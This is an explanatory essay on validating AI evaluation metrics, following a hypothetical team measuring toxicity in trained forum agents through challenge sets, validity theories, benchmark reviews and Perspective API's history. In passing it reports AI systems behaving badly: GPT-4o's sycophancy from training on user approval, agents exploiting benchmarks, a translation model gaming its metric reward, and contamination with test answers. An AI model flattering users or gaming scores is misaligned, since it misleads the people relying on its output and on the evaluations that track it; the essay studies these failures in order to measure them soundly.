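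Lin gives an example of a failure in the response process. GPT models appeared to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of these preferences reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Lin also cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which is evidence of poor internal structure. But high correlations between items aren't always reassuring. If a model gives the socially desirable answer to everything, its answers will be consistent but won't measure separate traits. If the classifier's insult and threat scores correlate at 0.98, both are probably measuring general unpleasantness.

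Using a score can have bad consequences even when the ratings come from the right people. OpenAI used thumbs-up signals from real users, among other measures, to train and evaluate a version of GPT-4o. Thomas and colleagues attribute the model's sycophancy to relying too heavily on those signals. The users presumably liked the answers, but their approval was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted.

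### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Convergent evidence is a correlation with other measures of the same or a related property. Discriminant evidence is a weak or absent correlation with things that the construct excludes. Suppose the classifier's scores (C) correlate at 0.60 with human toxicity ratings (H) and at 0.80 with the number of swear words (S), while the human ratings correlate with swearing at 0.50. The partial correlation estimates how closely the classifier and the raters agree once swearing is held constant:

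(r_CH − r_CS × r_HS) / √((1 − r_CS²)(1 − r_HS²)) = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0.38

If the ratings correlated with swearing at 0.75, the result would be zero, and swearing could account for all the agreement. Swearing is sometimes part of an insult, so this alone would not show that the classifier is invalid, but it would give the team a reason to look at insults without swearing and swearing without insults.

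Two automatic measures can also rely on the same cue, as related translation metrics do. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a relevance metric agrees with the links people click only because both respond to search terms in a page's title. If two measures disagree, either measure could be wrong, or it could be wrong to expect them to agree.

Correlations across language models are especially easy to misread, because large models tend to do better at everything. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.81. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities, to a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in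 for model size.

Kearns instead fitted a "structured capabilities model", which assumes that size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and allows for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model fitted the data better after adjusting for its complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This is good evidence that the estimated abilities don't merely reflect size. But accurate prediction cannot show that a factor called "reasoning" measures what people mean by reasoning.

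### Known groups and edited texts

In a known-groups test, researchers check whether a metric separates groups they already know to differ. The forum team could compare 200 posts that moderators removed for personal attacks with 200 from a friendly gardening thread. They could summarize the result with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random post from the first group scores higher than a random post from the second. This is 0.5 if the metric does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the groups perfectly.

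Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a metric's validity, but passing is weak evidence for it, because the two groups also differ in topic, length and swearing. A metric that only counts swear words might pass.

A stricter test changes one feature of a text at a time. Thomas and colleagues have deliberately worsened parts of a search engine, such as its spelling correction, to see whether relevance labels reflected the change. Because they control the size of the damage, they can also find out how small a difference a metric detects. For the forum, the edits might look like this:

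| Edit | Before | After | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friendly swearing | "That's a good idea" | "That's a damn good idea" | No change |
| Remove swearing from an insult | "You're a damn fool" | "You're a fool" | Still toxic |
| Change the target | "You're a fool" | "I'm a fool" | Falls |
| Add an insult to a long, friendly post | Ten helpful sentences | The same, then "not that you'd understand" | Rises |

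People should check the edited posts, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning more than its writer intended.

Pita describes how badly a system can fail such a test. Researchers trained several language models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, but the models learned to output "yes" when the sentences shared most of their words. On new cases where that rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and experts scored 97%.

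Pita proposes making such shortcuts easier to find by dividing a construct into parts. An LLM checks each part separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers. On the forum, a post might count as toxic if it addresses another user, demeans that user and is not a joke between friends. When a label is wrong, the team can see which part failed. But the LLM could still use a shortcut for any part, and quoting a phrase does not prove that it determined the answer. The team would need to test each part with edited texts too.

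### What WMT's challenge sets found

A challenge set is a collection of test cases designed to expose particular weaknesses. At WMT, some teams write the cases, metric developers run their metrics on them, and the teams that wrote the cases analyse the scores. Lavie and colleagues describe four challenge sets from 2025.

CoDrift contains 3,326 items in which a translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent but irrelevant text. The items vary in how long the extra text is and how close it stays to the topic. Several metrics, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often gave these translations high scores. Such a metric can still agree well with people on a normal test set, where few translations have this fault. But a system trained with the metric as its reward could learn to produce the fault, as Liu and colleagues' model learned to write every translation twice.

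GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias using pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person with a particular job. The source text doesn't specify the person's gender, so both versions should get nearly the same score. All the metrics gave them significantly different scores, but with more than 8,500 source texts for each language pair, even small gaps can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The average gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

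A smaller set, MSLC25, included empty translations and text in the wrong language, and some metrics gave them unexpected scores.

A challenge set can show that a weakness exists, but not how much it affects a benchmark. To measure the effect, the forum team would have to count how often the feature that triggers the weakness occurs in its agents' posts. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of harmless posts that contain friendly swearing. If such posts grow from 1% of the forum to 10% after training, their contribution to the flagged rate grows from 0.4 to 4 percentage points. That increase of 3.6 points is larger than the smallest difference the team had agreed to count as a finding.

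### Three accounts of validity

Researchers disagree about what this evidence is supposed to prove. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things, which they called a nomological network. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validation as an argument from a score to an interpretation and a use. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores.

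| Account | What it demands of the forum's classifier |
|---|---|
| Nomological network | A theory of toxicity, and scores that relate to other measures as the theory predicts |
| Argument from score to use | Support for every step from a post's score to the decision based on it |
| Causal account | Posts that really differ in toxicity, and evidence that this difference produces the scores |

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends the first account for language models. On this view, researchers should write down the network before they build a benchmark. For reasoning, they might start from a well-supported theory of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrower tasks and predicts that it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They would then build a test for each task, combine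 the results and check whether the correlations match the predictions.

The best argument for this approach is that it makes researchers explain what they mean by a word like "reasoning" without having to prove that a model has a faculty of reasoning. Borsboom objected that few psychological terms have a unique place in such a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists could rarely test the same people on enough constructs, whereas researchers can easily give a language model more tests. Kearns's results weaken that reply, because more tests do not help if model size drives the correlations between them.

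Messick and Kane's account is strongest where a score leads to a decision. To stop a company from releasing the agents, the forum team would have to argue that the labelled posts represent the forum, that the forum resembles the place where the company will use the agents, and that the harm justifies the delay. Agreement with raters supports only an early step in this argument. Freiesleben objects that this account says too little about what toxicity or reasoning is. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network, so the two accounts can work together.

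The causal account is attractive because it explains why a correlation can be misleading. On this account, a thermometer is valid because heat moves the mercury, while a swear-word counter does not measure insults, however well its counts correlate with them. Freiesleben considers this causal requirement too strong for language models because nobody has found a mechanism inside them that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. Lin raises a similar problem with a model that writes "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety presupposes a continuing self and a body that threats can harm, and researchers have not established that current models have either.

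The accounts part ways in cases like these:

- a. On one forum, every insult contains swearing and no other post does. A swear-word counter would have all the correlations that the network predicts. The causal account would reject it anyway. On Messick and Kane's account, the team could use it to sort posts for moderators, but not to compare agents whose style might change.
- b. A classifier responds to real insults and nothing else, and a company uses it to delete every agent that insults someone, including agents that play villains in a game. On the causal account, the measurement is valid and the company has made a bad decision. On Messick's, the evidence does not support this use of the score, so validity itself is in doubt.
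- c. The team's theory predicts that toxic posts drive people away, but high-scoring posts attract replies. Either the classifier or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

Edited texts can help with the third case. If the classifier responds correctly when someone adds or removes an insult, the team has reason to doubt its theory instead.

For the forum team's claim, the causal requirement is the most important, because training may break a correlation that held beforehand. It is also easier to meet here than for reasoning, because the team defined toxicity as a property of posts, which it can edit. The team would need to consider what exists inside a model only if it claimed that its agents had become hostile.

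### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of validity in papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed 46,114 papers to the 445 benchmarks in their review, which 29 experts read. These are some of the results:

| What the benchmark had | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what it measured | 78.2% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
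| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, and only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. At least 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their test items from whatever data was easy to obtain, which affects their content. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it gives little idea of how the model handles harder numbers.

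The finding that about half the papers offered some evidence of validity is probably generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Differences of a few percentage points in the review's results also mean little, because when two experts read 46 of the papers, their agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52.

### Agent-ValueBench: a worked validity argument

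*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full validity argument, based on Messick's work. The benchmark contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to use tools and two values, such as loyalty and fairness, conflict. Each task comes with two example runs, one for each value. An LLM judge scores what the agent does against a rubric derived from those examples.

All the raters were psychologists. They practised on a batch that did not count. In most of the studies, they could not see which model had produced a run, what score the judge had given it or which value the designers had intended.

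| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tasks realistic and coherent? | Three psychologists rated 120 tasks | 4.34 out of 5 on average |
| Do the example runs express the intended value? | Six psychologists rated 240 runs | 4.61 out of 5 for the intended value, 1.74 for the opposing one |
| Can people identify that value without being told? | The same six made 1,440 judgements | 93.8% correct |
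| Does the judge apply the rubrics as people do? | Three psychologists scored 100 agent runs | Same favoured value, or a near-tie, in 92 |
| Does the judge give the same scores again? | Five repeats on the same runs | 94.8% of item scores identical |

The second row combines convergent and discriminant evidence. If the psychologists had only liked well-written runs, they would have rated both values highly. When the judge disagreed with people about a rubric item, it most often gave full credit where they gave half.

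Dong and colleagues also ran a check that is less informative than it looks. In 1,200 real runs, they counted how many steps from each of two examples an agent had followed. The value whose example had more matching steps agreed with the judge's verdict 90.6% of the time, but only 12.8% after they swapped the two examples' labels. The rubrics came from those same examples, so swapping the labels was bound to reverse most of the results. They accept that this is evidence of internal consistency and rely on the blind ratings for independent support.

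The argument also lacks evidence from relations to other variables. Nobody has shown that an agent that scores low on privacy here handles private data carelessly elsewhere, and the benchmark's own results give some reason to doubt it. Dong and colleagues define values as "trans-situational" priorities, which should hold across situations. They ran the same models in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. A model's score for a value varied across harnesses by more than one point out of ten in 74% of 93 comparisons, although the average standard deviation between repeated runs was only 0.31.

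The researchers interpret this as showing how harnesses change agents' values. But the scores could also be measuring something less stable than a value, such as a habit of working with particular tools. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings of the tasks and rubrics. It would help to test whether the scores predict behaviour on unrelated tasks in the same harness.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

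Few teams can afford to collect all this evidence, but they do not need all of it for every claim. Agent-ValueBench needed psychologists to review thousands of tasks, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal evaluation may be less useful than a cheaper one with acceptable validity. Lin argues that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. Using an LLM to sort texts may require only accuracy and reliability, while claiming that it simulates anxiety also requires evidence about the construct.

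| Claim about the forum | Evidence needed beyond agreement |
|---|---|
| Moderators should read these posts first | Usually none, if most of the posts at the top of the list are toxic |
| People would call more of the agents' posts toxic after training | Raters who suit the definition, and labelled posts that represent both versions |
| The agents insult people more, whatever words they use | Edited texts, known groups, and comparisons with swearing and slang |
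| Training made the agents hostile | All of the above, and similar behaviour in other settings |

If someone will act on the scores, the team also has to examine the consequences of using them, even if its claim about them is modest. For example, a wrong score does more harm when a filter deletes flagged posts automatically than when a moderator reads them first and can correct mistakes.

Some of the stronger evidence takes fairly little time to collect. Writing 200 pairs of edited posts at two minutes a pair takes about seven hours, and having three people check all 400 posts at thirty seconds each takes another ten. The 2,000 labels in the team's plan take 50 hours. If the team cannot spare the extra 17 hours, it can still make the claim in the second row, because its plan already covers most of the work for that claim.

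## Does a validation carry over to new systems, tasks and languages?

If the forum's classifier passes every check in the team's plan, the team knows that one version of the classifier agreed with a particular group of raters on 2,000 English posts from two versions of the team's agents. If the team later moves the agents to a newer language model, opens a Portuguese forum or hires new raters, the old result gives some reason to expect good agreement, but nobody has measured agreement under the new conditions.

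Huidrom and Belz (2025) argue in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* that, strictly speaking, researchers must compare an LLM judge with human ratings again for every new judge model, task or domain. LLM judges often agree well with people but sometimes don't, and nobody can predict which will happen. Repeating the comparison brings back the human evaluation work that the judge was supposed to save.

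GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from excellent to worse than chance across the tasks in JUDGE-BENCH. On ProactBench, the size of GPT-5.5's lead depended heavily on which model was the judge. Even on the same task, a judge's error rates can differ between two systems.

### Languages

At WMT 2025, the performance of the same metrics varied widely between languages. The table shows some F1 scores for detecting catastrophic translations from English. Polyic-3 is a neural metric related to COMET.

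| Rater | F1 for Bhojpuri | F1 for Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 78% | 86% |
| Polyic-3 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude 4 | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 74% |
| Sentinel-src, which never sees the translation | 18% | 8% |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric overall at ranking systems that year and the best at finding catastrophic translations into Serbian. Relying on either result would have led a team to choose a worse metric for Bhojpuri, where Polyic-3 did much better despite being a poor choice for Serbian.

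Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little training data, whatever their quality. A penalty that is the same for every system would not change the ranking within a language, but it would make comparisons between languages misleading, for example if the forum team wanted to know whether its agents are more toxic in Portuguese than in English.

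Translating a benchmark raises a similar problem. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. Kendall's rank correlation between the translated and native tests ranged from 0.89 for tests based on school subjects to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, these correlations mean that the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order in the best case and about 75% in the worst.

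Large models do well on most tests, so some of this agreement could reflect size alone. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether the translated score still helped predict the native one after accounting for model size and reading ability in the language. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variance (95% interval 3.8% to 25.3%). The added value was robust in four of the seven comparisons, marginal in two, and not significant for SwedishFacts.

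Local content is a likely reason, since nearly all the SwedishFacts questions depend on knowledge of Swedish culture, compared with about 14% of those in Skolprov. But SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended answers, so the format could be responsible instead. With 29 models, there could also be a modest effect that didn't reach significance.

### Simulated users

Many benchmarks for customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer, so changing that model changes the test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

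Simulated users also made the agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Errors like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of difficult tasks and 60% of moderate ones with real users, but on 30% and 70% with simulated users. With equal numbers of each task type, both averages are 50% and the simulation appears accurate. If a new edition of the benchmark has 80% difficult tasks, the real success rate is 44% and the simulated one is 38%.

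The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Caban cites calibration errors of 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for AAVE speakers. Calibration error measures the gap between results with simulated and real users. A company that checked its simulator only with speakers of Standard American English would underestimate the error for AAVE speakers.

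*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, helps to explain such errors. The simulated users gave more information at the start than real users did and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. The models in the study also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. Simulations are still useful for fast, repeatable comparisons, but an agent that does well with a cooperative simulator may fail with an impatient customer.

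The forum has the same limitation. Its agents learned to get replies from other agents, so even a perfect classifier could not show how they would behave among people.

### Do losses of validity multiply?

An agent benchmark can lose validity when someone writes the tasks, when a model plays the users and when a judge scores the result. Caban proposes combining the three:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

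V₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well the judge agrees with people. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a benchmark has V₁ = 0.70, V₂ = 0.80 and V₃ = 0.75, the product is 0.42.

Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it assumes the losses are independent. To see how much independence matters, suppose bad tasks spoil 30 of 100 test runs, the simulator spoils 20 and the judge spoils 25.

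| How the problems overlap | Runs with no problem |
|---|---|
| As much as possible, so that the bad tasks include every spoiled run | 70 |
| Independently | 42 |
| Never | 25 |

Caban warns that the product can be too high if one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, because they may share biases that separate checks of each stage don't reveal. But the first row shows that dependence between stages can also make the product too low, so on this reading it isn't an upper limit. Caban advises against basing important decisions on a benchmark whose product is 0.50 or less, and recommends redesigning the benchmark if it is 0.30 or less. The range in the table includes both thresholds.

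The factors are also hard to estimate separately. Caban's value of V₁ for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, comes from a fault in the scoring, which belongs to V₃. The value for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from its airline tasks, so it is valid only if a finding carries over from one to the other. V₃ is undefined where a fixed program does the scoring. Caban therefore doesn't calculate the product for any real benchmark.

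The formula is still a useful reminder that an excellent judge cannot make up for unrealistic users. I would use it to decide which stage to check first, but I wouldn't publish the product as a measure of validity.

### When systems outgrow their raters

Human ratings do not always carry over either. Huidrom and Belz examined three human evaluations, each of which two other teams had repeated under closely matched conditions. In all three cases, one repeat agreed with the original and the other did not. In an evaluation of basketball summaries, one repeat confirmed every finding. The other confirmed only a third of them and ranked a simple template system first, although the original raters had ranked it last. A metric's validation result would have depended on which raters the researchers hired.

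Huidrom and Belz suggest using LLMs to settle conflicts between an original study and its repeat. In each case, several groups of LLMs agreed with one another and with the original study. This makes it more likely that the repeat was faulty, but the LLMs could share a bias with the original raters, and one of the three comparisons involved only three systems.

As systems improve, their remaining errors also become harder for raters to see. The crowd workers who ranked a professional translation below every machine translation may already have had this difficulty. A more recent example comes from software benchmarks, where human experts approved the tests used for scoring.

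### Software tests that wore out

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch without seeing the tests used to check it. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with serious faults.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions over a detail the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function.

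At least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 problems were not a random sample. The faulty problems matter more as models improve, because they can make up a larger share of the failures. A model that solves 40% of the problems fails 300, and the 82 known faulty ones can be at most 27% of those. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures, and up to 82 of them could be on those faulty problems. By then, a further improvement in the score might have had little to do with programming ability.

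Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original patches or problem descriptions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision found that 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed about 8 to 14 percentage points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete patches could pass.

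### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can also pass the tests without being one that a project would use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. Adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the share of patches they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for poor style and others for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code.

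The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68 but did not include the uncertainty in that figure, which has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Recalculating from METR's figures with this interval gives an adjusted gap of anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, so a gap clearly exists. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

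METR checked 27 problems for valid patches that the tests had rejected, and found such a patch in only one. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because the two checked different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, in problems that o3 did not solve consistently. METR looked at patches that had actually failed, and a patch that fails an overly strict test may still be wrong.

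Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built its benchmark FrontierCode around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how the maintainers who write each task check its grading:

- a. They try to pass with a solution that they know is wrong or incomplete.
- b. They write a valid solution that differs from the original, to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it.
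- c. They write four solutions of different quality and check that the scores separate them.
- d. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher review the task and send it back if necessary.

This is a good way to find faults before release, and the forum team could try similar attacks on its classifier. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% below SWE-Bench Pro's, but in the same announcement it also describes the 81% as a reduction in misclassifications of both kinds. It doesn't report how often the finished grader agrees with a maintainer on new patches. Part of the grading also relies on LLMs, including one that adapts the tests to fit each solution, so the grader would need to be checked again if that model were replaced.

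The research organisation Epoch AI rates benchmarks on its website. It labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades earlier with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe, such as death. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats.

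The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Over an average of about ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate, probably by causing fatal heart rhythms.

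Counting irregular heartbeats helped predict which untreated patients would die, but it failed as a measure of the drugs' effect, because the drugs also affected survival in another way. Training the forum's agents is also an intervention. If it changes their slang as well as their toxicity, the classifier can fail to measure how training affects toxicity, even if it agrees with people on thousands of ordinary posts.

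In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome. For the forum, they would be:

- a. Training changes the classifier's scores.
- b. Training changes how toxic the posts are.
- c. The scores are related to toxicity.
- d. Once someone knows a post's score, knowing whether it came from before or after training adds nothing about how likely it is to be toxic.

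The last condition is the important one, and the usual validation study doesn't test it. In symbols,

P(toxic | score, version) = P(toxic | score)

The condition is very strict, and it can fail even when the classifier works exactly as before. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 97% while the true rate of toxicity rises from 1.3% to 9.1%. About 26% of flagged posts are toxic before training and 73% after, because there are more toxic posts to find. The condition fails, but the team could still correct the classifier's scores. A failure is therefore a reason to check the error rates and doesn't prove that the classifier is useless.

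Medical statisticians also compare results across many trials to see whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The forum team could do the same by training several versions of its agents with different rewards and checking whether changes in classifier scores predict changes in human ratings. Collecting ten thousand more posts from the original agents would not test this.

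### When to check again

| Event | First thing to check |
|---|---|
| The classifier's owner releases a new version | Old posts, scored again |
| The agents get a new language model or a new reward | Flagged posts from the new agents |
| The forum adds a language or a very different topic | A full validation in that language or topic |
| The team hires new raters or rewrites their instructions | Old posts, labelled again |
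| Scores approach the maximum | The remaining failures, and a sample of the passes |

A new generation of models should prompt a check even if the benchmark stays the same. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) found that the share of passes that agents got by exploiting a benchmark rose and fell sharply from one generation to the next.

Most of these checks can start small. The team should keep 1,000 old posts with their scores and rescore them every month, because the classifier's owner may retrain it without notice. Rescoring takes minutes and needs no raters.

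To check for new false alarms, people can label 50 randomly chosen flagged posts from the latest agents. This is far more efficient than labelling random posts, because every false alarm is among the flagged ones. With 10% of posts flagged, the results should be roughly as follows:

| False alarm rate | Toxic posts expected among 50 flagged |
|---|---|
| 3%, as before | 36 |
| 6% | 22 |
| 8% | 11 |

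The team could decide in advance to repeat the full validation if fewer than 25 of the 50 are toxic. This rule would catch a rise in the false alarm rate to 6% about 80% of the time, and a rise to 8% almost always. It would rarely trigger an unnecessary validation, even if the original rate was really 4%.

Flagged posts don't show what the classifier misses, so the team could add 50 posts that scored just below the cut-off and some insults edited to avoid swearing. Mixing in 50 old posts without telling the raters would show whether the raters' standards have changed. With three raters spending thirty seconds each per post, these 150 posts would take under four hours of combined rating time, compared with 50 hours for the original 2,000.

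For simulated users, Caban recommends running at least 50 tasks with both the simulator and real people, separately for at least two groups of speakers. A success rate measured on 50 tasks can have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a check this small would detect a badly wrong simulator but could easily miss a 9-point error.

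## When can a classifier's score support a claim about toxicity?

For most of the past decade, a research team that needed a toxicity classifier would probably have chosen Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's errors are unusually well documented, so its record is a good guide to what the forum team can expect from any toxicity classifier.

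### How Perspective became the standard

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia and launched in 2017. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, report that the first model learned from 100,000 comments, each labelled ten times. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that had used or studied it:

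| What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested Perspective as a classifier | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured online discussion with it | 50 |
| Filtered training data with it | 29 |
| Criticised it | 18 |

It remained in use after Jigsaw announced the closure. In May 2026, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) published a study that used it to score posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election.

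RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020, made Perspective a standard measure of toxicity in language models. It uses 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the model's continuations. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, adopted 1,000 of the prompts, with five continuations each.

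Taking the worst of 25 attempts magnifies false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a measured probability of toxicity of 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions to annotators were looser, because a comment could count as toxic if it met either condition.

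Rude posts often don't drive people away. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger, wider and deeper reply trees. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. A rude post that attracts forty replies on the forum would be toxic under the annotators' instructions but perhaps not under the definition, and a reward for replies might encourage such posts.

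The number itself is also easy to misread. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities of toxicity. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. If a score s is an accurate probability on that set, the probability on a forum where a share π of posts is toxic is

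sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

A post that scores 0.8 then has a 17% chance of being toxic if 5% of the forum's posts are toxic, and a 4% chance if 1% are. This assumes that the forum's toxic and harmless posts each resemble their counterparts in Jigsaw's set.

Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings and found that raters judged only 37% of comments scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 to be toxic, and 51% of those scoring higher. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", so a lower threshold would have given higher figures. Swearing caused many of the worst errors. Of 100 comments that Perspective greatly overrated, 82 contained profanity that the raters did not find toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater considered it harmless.

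### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. The paper reports a 49% reduction, though its counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

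The later scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct known biases, but comparing scores from different dates causes problems. HELM had kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models, the results changed for 13, which shifted the ranks of 24 of the 37. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Since a 1.7-point change can move a model twelve places, the ranking would be fragile even if the classifier were stable.

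The forum team could make the same mistake with its two versions. If it scored the early posts before an update like this one and the later posts after it, the share flagged after training might be about 5% instead of 10%, which would hide most of the rise. The team should save the text of every post, score both sets on the same day and record the date.

From January, nobody will be able to score text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues collected its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and have released them. Researchers can still use these scores to compare other classifiers with Perspective's last versions, but not to find out how it would have scored a new post.

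### Incivility, identity and sarcasm

Some of Perspective's worst results come from studies of something other than toxicity. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared Perspective's scores with human labels of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, which is the same F1 that flagging every tweet would give if a fifth of them were uncivil.

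Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, show how this can reverse a comparison. They collected 51 transcripts of news programmes on PBS, MSNBC and Fox News, and two people each rated the tone of 219 excerpts of about 200 words. The table shows the order from most to least uncivil.

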